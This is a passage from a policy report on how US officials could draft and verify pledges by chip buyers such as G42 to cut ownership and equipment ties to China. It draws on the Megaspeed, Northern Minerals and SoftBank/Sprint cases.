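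| Which affiliates? | The Company, its ultimate parent and every company that either controls sign this agreement and sell their Chinese Holdings. | The parent keeps, or buys, what the Company gives up. |
| To whom? | The signatories may sell only to a buyer that the agency has approved, that shares no controlling owner with them, and that has neither borrowed from them nor agreed to sell back. | The Company parks the shares with a friendly buyer. |
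| By when? | Every sale closes by 30 June 2027. Until then the signatories do not vote the shares, appoint directors or receive non-public information. | The sale is always about to happen, and the Company keeps its influence meanwhile. |
| On what evidence? | Within 10 days of each sale, the Company delivers the signed contract, the bank's record of payment, the new share register and the names of everyone who owns more than 5% of the buyer. | The only proof is a press release, or the buyer's real owner stays hidden. |
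| Who may look? | On 48 hours' notice, the agency and an auditor it has approved may read the signatories' accounts and interview their staff, in any country. | The relevant records sit with an affiliate abroad. |
| What must they report? | The signatories acquire no new Chinese Holding while they use the chips. A named officer reports any suspected breach within 48 hours and certifies compliance each year. | The Company buys the shares back once officials have closed the file. |
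| What follows a breach? | Chip deliveries stop, and an independent trustee may sell any remaining Chinese Holding. The signatories waive sovereign immunity and accept the jurisdiction of the federal court in Washington. | The Company breaks the promise and loses nothing. |

A bare promise to sell would have allowed G42's reported transfer of its Chinese holdings to Lunate, another company that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. The restriction on buyers above would have required G42 to find an unrelated buyer or ask Washington for an exception.

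The affiliates clause would probably be the hardest to obtain, because a company cannot bind its own parent. The parent has to sign, and a ruling family or a state fund may have Chinese investments that it values more than one subsidiary's chips. If the parent refused, American officials would have to choose between a narrower promise and no deal.

The broad definition of a holding also creates paperwork, because it sets no minimum and would cover even a few shares in an index fund. A 5% minimum would remove much of that paperwork, but it would also let the company keep a 4.9% stake in anything it chose.

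Even a well-drafted pledge cannot prove that the seller and buyer have no secret side agreement. Drafters can require a named officer to certify that none exists, so that hiding one would at least involve a false statement to the US government.

All eight clauses deal with investments alone. Equipment, staff and customers would each need a set of their own.

### Duties that end and duties that don't

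Governments disagree, and are sometimes inconsistent themselves, about how much of a pledge should be lasting duties, such as the ban on new Chinese shares, rather than acts with a deadline, such as the sale.

In the White House memorandum *America First Investment Policy* (February 2025), President Trump wrote that his administration would stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from adversary countries. He added that agreements in general should consist of "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *President Trump Announces America First Investment Policy*, expected agreements with investors from allied countries to include target dates as well.

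Yet the same memorandum depends on a promise that investors can never finish keeping. It would ease restrictions on foreign investors in sensitive businesses "in proportion to their verifiable distance and independence" from the practices of China and other adversaries, and it would require investors on a new fast track to "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries". To meet both of the memorandum's aims, officials must either check an investor's distance once, before admitting it, or find a way to keep checking that is not burdensome.

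There is a good case for duties that end, because the company knows what compliance will cost and when it will be over. Officials also have a limited number of inspectors, and every permanent duty adds to their work. An agreement that nobody has time to check may be worse than none, because it lets people assume the risk has been dealt with. MLex notes that lighter oversight would cut compliance costs, but asks whether companies will keep honoring their agreements if inspections decline.

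The case for lasting duties is stronger for chips than for many investments, because a buyer has the most reason to comply before the chips arrive, and the chips keep working for years afterwards. A one-time act, such as selling a shareholding or removing a rack of Chinese switches, can end an existing tie but can't control who rents the chips later.

Telecoms regulators still use lasting duties. The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) required certain cable licensees to file annual reports, so officials do not have to negotiate that duty with each company. Team Telecom also still signs individual agreements. In December 2025, it reached a provisional one with a Meta subsidiary so that a cable called Anjana could open while the two sides worked on final terms (FCC, 2025).

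An expiry date is a reasonable compromise. Permission lapses on a known day unless the company shows again that it has kept its promises, so the burden of proof stays with the company and officials can plan the work. G42's April 2027 deadline has this form, although it is not tied to any published promise about China. But officials may see little between renewals, so the most serious risks still need continuous reporting.

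### Putting numbers on distance from China

The Treasury is working on a way to measure "verifiable distance". Its Known Investor Program would collect information from frequent foreign investors before they file a deal, so that CFIUS could review the deal faster. CFIUS has run a pilot since May 2025, and *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the full programme should start in 2027. The programme covers investments in the United States, not access to chips, but drafters of chip pledges could borrow its tests.

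Officials set out draft tests in the Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). An investor would be ineligible if, among other things:

- it or its parent has its headquarters in an adversary country;
- an adversary government, or anyone on six US blacklists, owns more than 10% of it or can appoint a director;
- any other company based in an adversary country, or any national of one, owns more than 25%;
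- any director or officer is a national of an adversary country or mainly located in one;
- more than half its employees are in adversary countries;
- to the best of its knowledge, it uses equipment from a company on any of three of the blacklists;
- CFIUS has notified it within five years that it broke a material term of an earlier agreement.

These questions have yes-or-no answers, so they are much easier to check than a pledge to cut "ties", but some of the tests give odd results. Read literally, the 25% test would allow four unrelated Chinese companies to each own a quarter of the investor. An investor with 49% of its staff in China would pass the employee test, while one that knew of a single Huawei router on its network would fail the equipment test, because Huawei is on the Entity List.

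Investors who pass the tests would then fill out a long questionnaire covering every owner with a stake above 5%, investment partners in adversary countries, government subsidies from those countries, and investments planned there over the next 24 months. Ownership can be hard to see from outside. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a German-registered drug company that tried to buy another German firm with American operations. CFIUS flagged the deal because the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese investment firm.

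The programme relies heavily on investors' honesty, because they would apply the eligibility tests to themselves, without individual advice from CFIUS, and certify that their answers were complete and accurate. The Treasury has asked the public how often investors should update those answers. Until it decides, it is unclear whether "verifiable distance" will describe an investor's position when it applies or when it invests.

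### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

The Treasury would keep the questionnaires confidential, as the law generally requires for information that companies give to CFIUS. Some of that secrecy is justified. GU Holdings, for example, has to hand over detailed network maps and the passport numbers of its vetted staff, which a foreign intelligence service would want. Companies are also likely to tell officials more if competitors can't read their answers. A Gulf government might also let a company promise more in private, because a public break with China could provoke Beijing.

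Agencies can publish a company's duties and keep the details confidential. The FCC posted the Google and Meta agreements in full on its website. Anyone can read in Google's agreement that GU Holdings must supply a network map, but the map stays with the government.

CFIUS publishes much less. Its annual report to Congress gives examples of the measures it has negotiated. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), which examines how well CFIUS monitored its agreements, is the public version of an earlier sensitive report and omits the information that the Treasury identified as sensitive.

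If a pledge's terms are secret, outsiders often can't tell whether something the company did broke them. Without the text of G42's 2023 understanding with BIS, for example, readers of the report about Lunate don't know whether the transfer broke the promise, kept it, or had official approval. Journalists and rival companies might notice a breach before an inspector does, but only if they know what the company promised.

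Secrecy can also keep the terms from the company's own staff, who are unlikely to report a breach of a clause they have never seen. GU Holdings must train the relevant staff in the agreement's duties every year and tell them that it will not punish anyone who reports a violation to management or the government. A company could do the same under a secret agreement, but its employees would have no public text to check their managers' account against.

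The best argument against publishing exact terms is that evaders will know how far they can go. If the limit on Chinese ownership is 25%, a careful buyer will stop at 24%. The Treasury accepted that drawback when it published its draft thresholds in the Federal Register and asked for public comment.

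## Checking that holdings were sold and who owns the firm

A company that promises to sell its Chinese investments can usually produce a signed contract as evidence of the sale. An inspector still has to check whether the company listed all its investments, whether the buyer is independent, and whether the company kept some control over the shares. Much the same checks can reveal a Chinese owner behind a company that wants chips.

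### Following the shares

The inspector starts by listing everything that the company and its affiliates held on a fixed date. The date should fall before talks with Washington began, since a company that expects to promise a sale can move assets elsewhere first. Audited accounts, bank statements and the share registers of subsidiaries supply most of the list. But accounts often group small investments together, and a stake in a fund may appear as one line even if the fund owns many Chinese companies. Payment records help fill these gaps because they may show money spent on investments missing from the list.

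The inspector then traces each holding, and the company itself, to a beneficial owner, the person or body that really controls or profits from it. The inspector reads the company's share register, then the register of any shareholder that is a company, and so on up to a person, a government or a company with widely traded shares. In Singapore and Hong Kong, anyone can buy filings that name a company's shareholders and directors, but in the British Virgin Islands shareholders' names are generally not public. Where public records run out, the inspector depends on documents from the company, such as trust deeds and nominee agreements (contracts under which one person holds shares for another), or on indirect signs such as shared addresses, directors or relatives.

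Verifying a sale requires tracing the buyer's owners as well as the firm's. A seller who accepts far less than the shares are worth may expect something else in return, and one who lent the buyer the money may get the shares back if the buyer fails to repay. The contract and bank records should show the price and any loan, but side agreements are harder to find. A buy-back option or an understanding about how the buyer will vote may be in a separate document or unwritten. The buyer has promised Washington nothing and need not open its books unless the seller made that a condition of the sale.

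Some months later, the inspector should make a new list and find out who now holds the shares the company sold. This is fairly easy for shares in a listed company, but for a private company the inspector may again need the buyer's help.

### How much ownership counts

After documenting the chain of owners, officials have to decide how much ownership is too much, and U.S. rules contain more than one test.

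The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs US financial sanctions, has long treated a company as blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it. In September 2025 BIS adopted a matching 50 percent rule for exports, known as the Affiliates Rule. Until then, the Entity List's restrictions applied only to companies that BIS had named on it, according to the law firm Steptoe. Under the new rule they also applied to any company in which listed companies held at least 50 percent "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate" (Federal Register, 2025). Stakes held by unlisted companies also counted if those companies were themselves restricted because of who owned them.

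Under that last provision, a company can be restricted even if a listed company's economic interest in it is below half. Suppose company A is on the Entity List and owns 60% of B, B owns 50% of C, and neither B nor C is listed. Multiplying along the chain gives A a 30% economic interest in C (0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30). Under the rule, however, an exporter applies the 50% threshold separately at each link. A owns at least half of B, so B is restricted. B in turn owns at least half of C, so C is restricted too.

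Multiplying the stakes gives A's share of C's profits. The rule comes closer to measuring A's power over C, because A's majority lets it direct B, and B's half of C is normally enough to block any decision that needs a majority of the votes.

| Ownership (A is on the Entity List) | A's share by multiplying | Does the 50 percent rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 60% of B, and B owns 50% of C | 30% of C | Yes, to B and C |
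| A owns 49% of B, and B owns all of C | 49% of C | No |
| A owns 50% of B, B owns 50% of C, and C owns 50% of D | 12.5% of D | Yes, to B, C and D |
| A owns 60% of B; A also owns 40% of E directly, and B owns 10% of E | 46% of E | Yes, to B and E (40% + 10%) |
| A and another listed company each own 25% of F | 25% of F | Yes, to F |

An owner can escape the rule fairly easily. If A cut its stake in B from 60% to 49%, the rule would no longer cover B or C, although A might still be by far the largest shareholder. BIS therefore told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a red flag and investigate, according to Steptoe. Exporters also had to find out who owned their customers, and BIS could hold them liable for a forbidden shipment even if they had made an honest mistake. An exporter who knew that a listed company owned part of a customer, but could not find out how much, had to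 resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exception.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025, with automatic return afterwards. A few days before the rule was due to return, BIS postponed the return until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), without giving a reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the delay to the truce. The rule was still suspended in early December 2026, so anyone drafting a pledge would need to write out the test in full, because a reference to the BIS rule would point to a text with no current effect.

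BIS estimated that the one-year suspension would spare exporters only 245 licence applications, but the rule may still have reached many companies. BIS generally presumes that it will refuse licences for companies on the Entity List, so many exporters would probably have dropped such customers without applying.

Unlike the 50 percent rule, the headquarters test in the chip rules depends on where a firm's ultimate parent is based, not on whether the parent is on a blacklist. If A were a Chinese firm that was not on the Entity List, the 50 percent rule would not apply to B or C. The headquarters test would probably still cover B, because A owns most of it. C's case would be arguable, because someone else owns the other half and might equally claim to be its parent.

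The headquarters test also has a gap when the ultimate owner is a person. People have no headquarters, so if a Chinese citizen owns a Singapore company outright, a plain reading of the test traces ownership no further than Singapore. A company can also rent an office in one country and call it the headquarters while its directors run the company from another.

Tests of control are meant to catch such cases. Officials ask who can appoint directors, veto decisions or call in a loan, and whether several small shareholders are acting together. The Treasury's draft tests for its Known Investor Program combine the two approaches by counting both an adversary government's shares and its power to appoint a director. Because control is a matter of judgement, these tests are harder to evade but also harder to comply with. A company can calculate whether it falls below a 50% ownership threshold, but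 it cannot be sure that officials will accept that its main lender has no influence.

### G42's China fund

The transfer of G42's China fund, 42XFund, shows how much can depend on who the buyer is. The fund said in February 2024 that it was out of China. In July, Bloomberg reported that Lunate had taken over the fund's management, citing people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg described the fund as having stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com, the Chinese online retailer.

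G42 and Lunate both trace back to Royal Group, Sheikh Tahnoon's private investment firm. Royal Group is G42's parent. It also owns most of International Holding Company, a listed conglomerate that Tahnoon chairs, and Lunate is a unit of that company. An inspector who knew the names of G42's and Lunate's parents could have found the link in an afternoon.

G42 referred questions about the transfer to 42XFund. 42XFund's representatives and the UAE government did not respond, and Lunate and Microsoft declined to comment. The wording of G42's promise is still secret, but an inspector can check the reported facts against several plausible wordings.

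| If G42 had promised that... | Effect of the reported transfer |
|---|---|
| "G42 will pare back its presence in China" | Probably kept. The phrase sets no amount, and G42 has one Chinese business fewer. |
| "G42 will own no shares in Chinese companies" | Kept, provided that G42 left no money of its own in the fund. |
| "42XFund will sell its Chinese investments" | Broken, if the fund still held the ByteDance and JD.com stakes when Lunate took over. |
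| "G42 will sell its Chinese investments to an unrelated buyer" | Broken. Royal Group stands above both seller and buyer. |
| "G42, its ultimate parent and every company they control will hold no Chinese investments" | Broken. The stakes stayed within the same group. |
| "G42 will sell only to a buyer that BIS has approved" | Unknown. BIS may have accepted Lunate in private. |

The February statement and the July report are consistent only under certain interpretations. G42 may have considered itself out of China once it no longer had the fund, even though the fund kept its shares. Or the fund may have sold its shares to a vehicle that Lunate then managed. To distinguish these possibilities, an inspector would need to know who had put money into the fund, who received its profits and whether Lunate paid anything for it. A change of manager alone doesn't answer these questions, because a manager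 can run a fund for an investor who keeps all the gains.

Whether the transfer was good enough also depends on what U.S. officials feared. Moving the fund to a financial firm reduced contact between G42's engineers and the companies in the fund's portfolio, which helped if officials feared that the engineers would share American technology with those companies. It did nothing to address a fear that the man who controls G42 had a financial interest in Chinese technology companies.

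### Megaspeed: a Singapore company with Chinese links

G42's owner was well known, but it has been much harder to determine who is behind Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company and large buyer of Nvidia chips. The Megaspeed case does not involve a sale of holdings.

According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), which carries a Reuters explainer, the company's filings show that it began in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023. Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed. Two Singapore citizens are the only officers listed for either company. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le, left Megaspeed in late 2023 after eight months as managing director.

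Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) gives a different account of Megaspeed's origin. It says that Huang founded the company in 2023, that Nvidia approved it within four days, and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Both accounts can be right if she built a new business inside an old company. An exporter who checked only the date of incorporation would have seen an eight-year-old firm.

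Megaspeed's accounts are more revealing than its share register. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, so someone must have financed that growth. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), a newsletter article that gathers the press reporting, cites a Financial Times story that the Chinese technology group Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Alibaba was also a customer.

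If the report is right, Alibaba had considerable leverage over Megaspeed without appearing among its owners. A loan does not count under the 50 percent rule, and a lender is not an ultimate parent. A test of control could detect this leverage, because a lender that can seize a large part of a business may be able to direct its decisions without owning any shares.

Other reporting concerns where Megaspeed was actually run. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, places its headquarters in a skyscraper in Singapore's Marina Bay district. Grunewald recounts that when New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. That would be a reason to ask whether the company's headquarters were really in Singapore. Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia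 Customer Megaspeed*, reports that corporate records connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment through a complex set of companies. Past investment alone would not make Megaspeed fail any of the American ownership tests, but it would justify more questions.

Renting chips to Chinese customers was generally lawful at the time. The more serious allegation is that some of the chips themselves went to China. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request. Nvidia found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000, according to Grunewald. It told US officials that two of the eight data-centre operators it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

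Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia "counted every one". But Nvidia has not published the number it found, which would be needed to resolve the gap in the audit. Such a gap does not prove smuggling, since servers may be in storage or under another company's name.

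Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In a statement of 23 December 2025, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. This is the company's own summary of the inspectors' conclusions. Nvidia says the claim that Megaspeed diverted chips was "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year".

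The authorities have said less about Megaspeed than the headlines suggest. Singapore police said in October 2025 that they were investigating the company over "suspected breaches of our domestic laws". A year later the home affairs ministry said the investigation was continuing. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police would be looking for something like fraud, and even a conviction might not establish who owned the company or where the chips went. The New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department began an investigation in late 2024 and later handed it to the Justice Department. US officials suspect that some chips reached China, but the press accounts mention no charges against Megaspeed.

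Separately, US intelligence agencies believed that Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing, according to the New York Times. China's embassy called the claims groundless smears, and Singapore's ministry said its authorities had not investigated her over alleged links to Chinese intelligence. In November 2026 Nvidia opened an investigation into its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, after he told the company that they had been in an intimate relationship. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that its secrets or national security were compromised. The relationship still matters to the evidence because Nvidia made the main count of Megaspeed's chips and Jensen Huang has vouched for the result.

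### Northern Minerals: shares that kept moving

The fullest public record of a government ordering a sale and then checking it comes from Australia. The case concerns Northern Minerals, which owns a deposit of dysprosium and terbium, rare earths used in heat-resistant magnets. Few such deposits exist outside China. The orders and several of the evasions are public in unusual detail, though the case does not involve chips.

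Yuxiao Fund, a Singapore company, held just under 10% of the miner Northern Minerals in 2022 and asked to go up to 19.9%. Australia's Treasurer, who decides such cases, refused in February 2023. Meanwhile, Indian Ocean International Shipping and Service, a company in the United Arab Emirates, was buying about 2.8%, too little on its own to count as a "direct interest". According to the Treasurer's lawyers in the Australian Treasury's *Concise statement* (2025), filed in the Federal Court, he treated Indian Ocean as an "associate" of Yuxiao Fund. Australian law counts associates' holdings together, which took Indian Ocean past the 10% threshold for a direct interest.

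In June 2024 the Treasurer ordered Yuxiao Fund, Indian Ocean and three other investors to sell a combined 613.6 million shares, about 10.4% of the company, within 60 days to people who were not their associates. In late July Indian Ocean transferred all its shares in the company to its sole director and shareholder. She transferred them back on 30 July and received them again on 6 August. Later that month she transferred her ownership of Indian Ocean to another woman, who became its director.

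By the deadline, the shares were no longer in Indian Ocean's name, and the new holder no longer owned Indian Ocean. Someone who checked only on that day might have seen a completed sale between unconnected parties. The order depended on who was an associate when the shares changed hands, so the later swap did not help Indian Ocean. In January 2026 the court ordered Indian Ocean and its former director to pay A$14 million in penalties. It was the first case any Treasurer had brought under foreign investment laws dating from 1975, according to the Australian Treasury's *Foreign investors penalised for breach of Australian laws* (2026).

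The Australian case resembles the reported 42XFund transfer, in which assets also passed to a party with the same owner. The Australian court could rule because the order was public and contained the words "not associates".

In April 2026 the Treasurer said he had reason to believe that Hong Kong Ying Tak, an import and export business, had acquired 361.5 million other shares in breach of the 2024 order. He barred Ying Tak from voting those shares or selling them before the next annual meeting. Black Stone Resources, one of the five original investors, was among the sellers, according to Reuters' *Australia blocks Hong Kong investor's voting rights on Northern Minerals* (2026).

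In May the Treasurer ordered six investors to sell almost 1.68 billion shares by 2 July. Northern Minerals' *Treasurer Issues New Disposal Orders over ~ 17.6% of NTU Shares* (2026) reproduces the orders, which give the dates when each investor bought shares.

| Investor | Share of the company to be sold | When it bought |
|---|---|---|
| Real International Resources (British Virgin Islands) | 6.48% | September 2023 to February 2025 |
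| Qogir Trading & Service (Hong Kong) | 5.48% | 2 September 2024 to January 2026 |
| Vastness Investment Group (British Virgin Islands) | 2.84% | 24 September 2024 |
| An individual in Shandong | 1.36% | December 2025 to January 2026 |
| Hong Kong Ying Tak | 1.00% | 13 November 2024 |
| An individual in Fujian | 0.42% | 24 September 2024 |

Qogir's purchases began on the last day for complying with the 2024 order, and three weeks later two other investors bought on the same day. Such coincidences prove nothing, but an inspector would look at them first. The investors on the list had to sell stakes totaling 17.58%, but none had to sell as much as 7%, so a test that disqualified only individual owners above 10% would have passed them all.

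Reporters used public filings to connect many of the investors. Dealreporter's *Inside Northern Minerals' investor network* identified 25 current or former directors and owners of the 11 investors in the two sets of orders. The most telling document was for Hainan Zi Ti Resources, a Chinese firm with three shareholders: a former director of Hong Kong Ying Tak (48%), a director of Real International (41%) and the sole director of Black Stone (11%). The three investors looked unrelated on Northern Minerals' register, but their current or former directors owned a company together in China.

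Dealreporter acknowledged that its method has limits. Business partners can invest in the same mine without acting together. Indian Ocean, an investor from the UAE, shares its name with a Hong Kong company whose director chairs several subsidiaries of a Chinese mining group, but a shared name is weaker evidence than a shared owner. The reporters found that Qogir had bought shares from Yuxiao Fund, but found no public information about Qogir's business. The Australian government has said little about how it thinks the investors are linked. China's foreign ministry objected in May to the "overexpansion of the concept of national security" and asked Australia to treat Chinese investors fairly.

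Even small stakes had carried influence. At the company's annual meeting in June 2024, days after the first order, the controller of Yuxiao Fund ran for the board against its wishes and fell one percentage point short of winning a seat.

Three of the six investors had not sold when Northern Minerals checked its register after the July deadline. The Treasurer then barred them from voting and the company from recognising their votes (Northern Minerals, *Federal Treasurer makes Interim Directions preventing voting*, 2026). The freeze limits what the investors can do with the shares but cannot make them sell. By October the government was calling nationalisation of the company an "option", according to China Money Network's *Nationalization Looms for Rare Earths Company Amid China-Linked Investor Dispute* (2026). On 8 December the Treasurer announced that he had sued those three and a fourth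 investor, the individual in Shandong, according to Котов's *Власти Австралии обратились в суд против четырёх инвесторов Northern Minerals* (2026).

Australian officials had help from the company whose shares were in question, which the inspector of a chip pledge would often lack. Northern Minerals is listed and has a register of its shareholders, and it wanted the investors gone, so it reported suspicious holdings itself. ByteDance is private and has no such reason to help Washington. To learn who now owns the shares that G42 gave up, an inspector would have to rely on voluntary answers from the seller, the buyer or ByteDance, unless the pledge had obliged the seller and buyer to answer.

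## Checking that equipment and suppliers were removed

Equipment ought to be easier to check than shares, since a stake in a private company may exist only in that company's books. An inspector can walk into a data centre and look for a Huawei switch, which takes up rack space, draws power and has a serial number. It is harder to find out what equipment was there at the start, where it went, and whether the supplier still has access to the network.

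### Inventory, removal and disposal

Inspectors need a starting inventory that lists every device from the banned suppliers on a fixed date, with its maker, model, serial number, location and software version. The company usually writes this list, so inspectors compare it with records kept for other purposes, such as purchase invoices, customs papers and maintenance bills. If the invoices show 400 servers and the list shows 360, the company has to account for the other 40.

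The FCC runs a programme that pays small American telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The baseline is the list of equipment in a company's network when it applied for the money, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The company can't shorten the list afterwards, but its final certificate covers only the equipment on it, so later purchases need a separate rule.

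A removal plan then sets the order of the sites, the replacement for each device and the dates. The order matters because a switch that carries customers' traffic has to stay in service until its replacement works. Companies in the FCC programme report progress every 90 days and certify that each report is accurate. Twice a year they also report in detail what they have removed, thrown away and bought. Reviewers check claims for payment against invoices and a catalogue of typical prices.

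The check on each device is complete when the company provides proof of disposal, which should be a recycler's receipt with serial numbers that match the inventory. Without one, the company could have moved the equipment to a warehouse or a sister company's data centre.

The inspector must also visit, but doesn't need to open every rack. If a fraction *p* of the racks still holds banned equipment, a random sample of *n* racks will include at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% chance of finding one requires checking 59 racks if 5% hold banned equipment, and about 600 if 0.5% do. Sampling can't detect equipment in a building that the company left off the list.

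Visits also depend on the company letting inspectors in. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications Services, finding that it had denied inspectors access to two premises. A company hiding banned equipment might choose to pay that rather than let inspectors in, although the FCC can also demand its money back from a company that breaks the programme's rules and doesn't fix the violation.

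### What a visit or a scan can miss

A network scan sends a query to every address on a network and records which devices reply. The reply often reveals the maker, because each manufacturer has its own blocks of hardware addresses. A scan can find a forgotten camera above a ceiling tile, but it misses any device that is switched off or on a separate network. An administrator can also disguise a device's maker by changing its hardware address in software. The FCC's report describes audits and site inspections but does not mention scans.

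Software is harder to find than hardware. Firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device, may come from a different company than the one on the label, and a supplier's management program can run on someone else's server. An inspector can therefore learn little about whose software is in use from Dell or Cisco badges alone.

| What may remain | Evidence that would reveal it | How an inspector could miss it |
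|---|---|---|
| Servers, switches and antennas | A site visit, serial numbers and a scan | They are in storage or in an unlisted building |
| Cameras, door locks and cooling controls | A site visit and a scan of the building's own network | They carry another company's brand |
| Software and firmware | Software inventories and configuration files | They run on another maker's hardware |
| Remote support | User accounts, firewall rules and session logs | The account is in a contractor's name |
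| Maintenance contracts | Payments to the supplier | A reseller takes the payments |
| Equipment at subsidiaries | A separate inventory signed by each subsidiary | The pledge doesn't cover them |

A maintenance engineer's account can stay active after the equipment it was created for is removed. The company can close such accounts in a day, but doing so while the old devices are still running may also cut off their security updates. A sensible plan would cut remote access first, apply any necessary updates by hand, and schedule devices exposed to the internet for removal first.

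### G42's Huawei equipment

In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out hardware purchases from Huawei, which had supplied it with servers and other data-centre equipment, according to Fortune (2023). This was G42's first public promise, and it would have allowed the company to keep running its existing Huawei machines for years.

The Biden administration would not let Microsoft invest in G42 until G42 made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei equipment from its networks, according to a policy brief from FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei*, citing the New York Times, reports that the deal covered Chinese equipment generally.

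The best evidence that G42 followed through comes from Microsoft officials, who told the CSIS researchers that Microsoft staff had visited G42 facilities and seen Huawei equipment being removed and discarded. This account is second-hand, and Microsoft has $1.5 billion invested in G42. It also doesn't establish how many sites the staff visited or what equipment remained when they left.

A G42 representative told the same researchers that the company was scrapping $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, though another conceded that much of it had already lost a lot of its value. The figure suggests that G42 was removing a lot of equipment, but nobody can work out what share without a total for what it owned at the start.

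The researchers toured one 21-megawatt data centre, which G42 and its data-centre company Khazna had built for Microsoft. It was one of the least likely places in the group to have old Huawei racks. Khazna reportedly had 24 data centres in the UAE at the time. The UAE government paid the travel costs of some members of the delegation but had no say in what they wrote.

In October 2025 Semafor described G42's data centres in the UAE as built from the ground up with hardware made only in Western countries. G42 had Huawei servers to scrap, so this can't be true of every site it has run, and the description presumably fits the newer ones. Semafor also reported that G42 keeps its computing systems physically separate from cameras and cooling, which would limit the damage if inspectors overlooked a Chinese camera.

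American officials have endorsed the result without publishing an inspection. In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the Microsoft deal a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). He was explaining a policy, and the removal may not have been finished by then, two months after the deal.

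Jacob Helberg's later testimony, in February 2026, was more specific. He told Congress that the ties were cut to the best of his knowledge, that the US had done "very thorough due diligence", and that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps", according to MEXC's repost of an article from the Gulf business site AGBI. But he credited those steps to the UAE government rather than to G42, and due diligence can mean anything from a site inspection to a review of documents. The monitoring system he praised at the same hearing would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users, as Combs reports, but it isn't designed to find Huawei equipment such as switches.

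G42 very probably removed a large amount of Huawei equipment. The public evidence doesn't show that it removed all of the equipment, or that it also dropped Huawei's software and support contracts.

### SoftBank, Sprint and Clearwire

The closest older case is from the US. In 2013 the Japanese group SoftBank was buying the US mobile operator Sprint for $20.1 billion. Sprint was also trying to take over Clearwire, a wireless broadband company with Huawei equipment at the edges of its network.

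Before officials approved the SoftBank/Sprint deal, the companies assured House Intelligence Committee Chairman Mike Rogers that they would keep Huawei out of Sprint's network and work to replace it in Clearwire's. Rogers said in the committee's *Chairman Rogers Statement on Proposed SoftBank/Sprint Deal* (2013) that he expected them to repeat those assurances to CFIUS.

CFIUS cleared the purchase in late May, after the companies signed a national security agreement. Press accounts describe three main terms:

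- Sprint's new board had to include a security director approved by the government.
- If Sprint gained control of Clearwire, the government could require it to remove "certain equipment" by 31 December 2016, according to eWeek's *Sprint, Softbank Enter National Security Agreement, Move on to FCC*. Next TV's *SoftBank/Sprint Deal Clears CFIUS Review* describes this as a one-time right.
- The government gained a continuing right to review and approve certain network suppliers. Fox Business' *Sprint, SoftBank Ink Key Security Pact With U.S. Amid China Jitters* calls it a veto over equipment purchases.

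Officials had wanted to monitor changes to Sprint's routers, servers and switches, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Sprint in Deal with U.S. Law Enforcement to Restrict China Gear* (2013).

The removal term was weaker than some public descriptions of it. SoftBank said it had "committed to remove" the equipment, in a statement quoted by the national security site Lawfare, and Fortune (2013) reported that it had agreed to remove everything at its own cost of $1 billion. But according to eWeek and Next TV, the agreement gave the government the option to require removal. If officials never used that option, Sprint could have kept the equipment without breaching the term.

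Sprint did gain control of Clearwire, but there seems to be no public confirmation that the government ordered the Huawei equipment removed or that it was gone by the deadline. The nearest evidence is in Sprint's accounts, which include $126 million in lease exit costs, mainly from shutting down WiMAX, the older wireless technology that Clearwire had used (Sprint, 2016). The shutdown may have made the Huawei equipment redundant, but an operator can switch off a base station without removing it.

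There is better evidence that the control over purchases lasted. In its annual report for the year to March 2015, Sprint told investors that the agreement limited its control over "vendor selection" and over some facilities, contracts and staff, and that this might materially raise its costs. Sprint had little reason to exaggerate this burden to its shareholders.

### The FCC's removal programme

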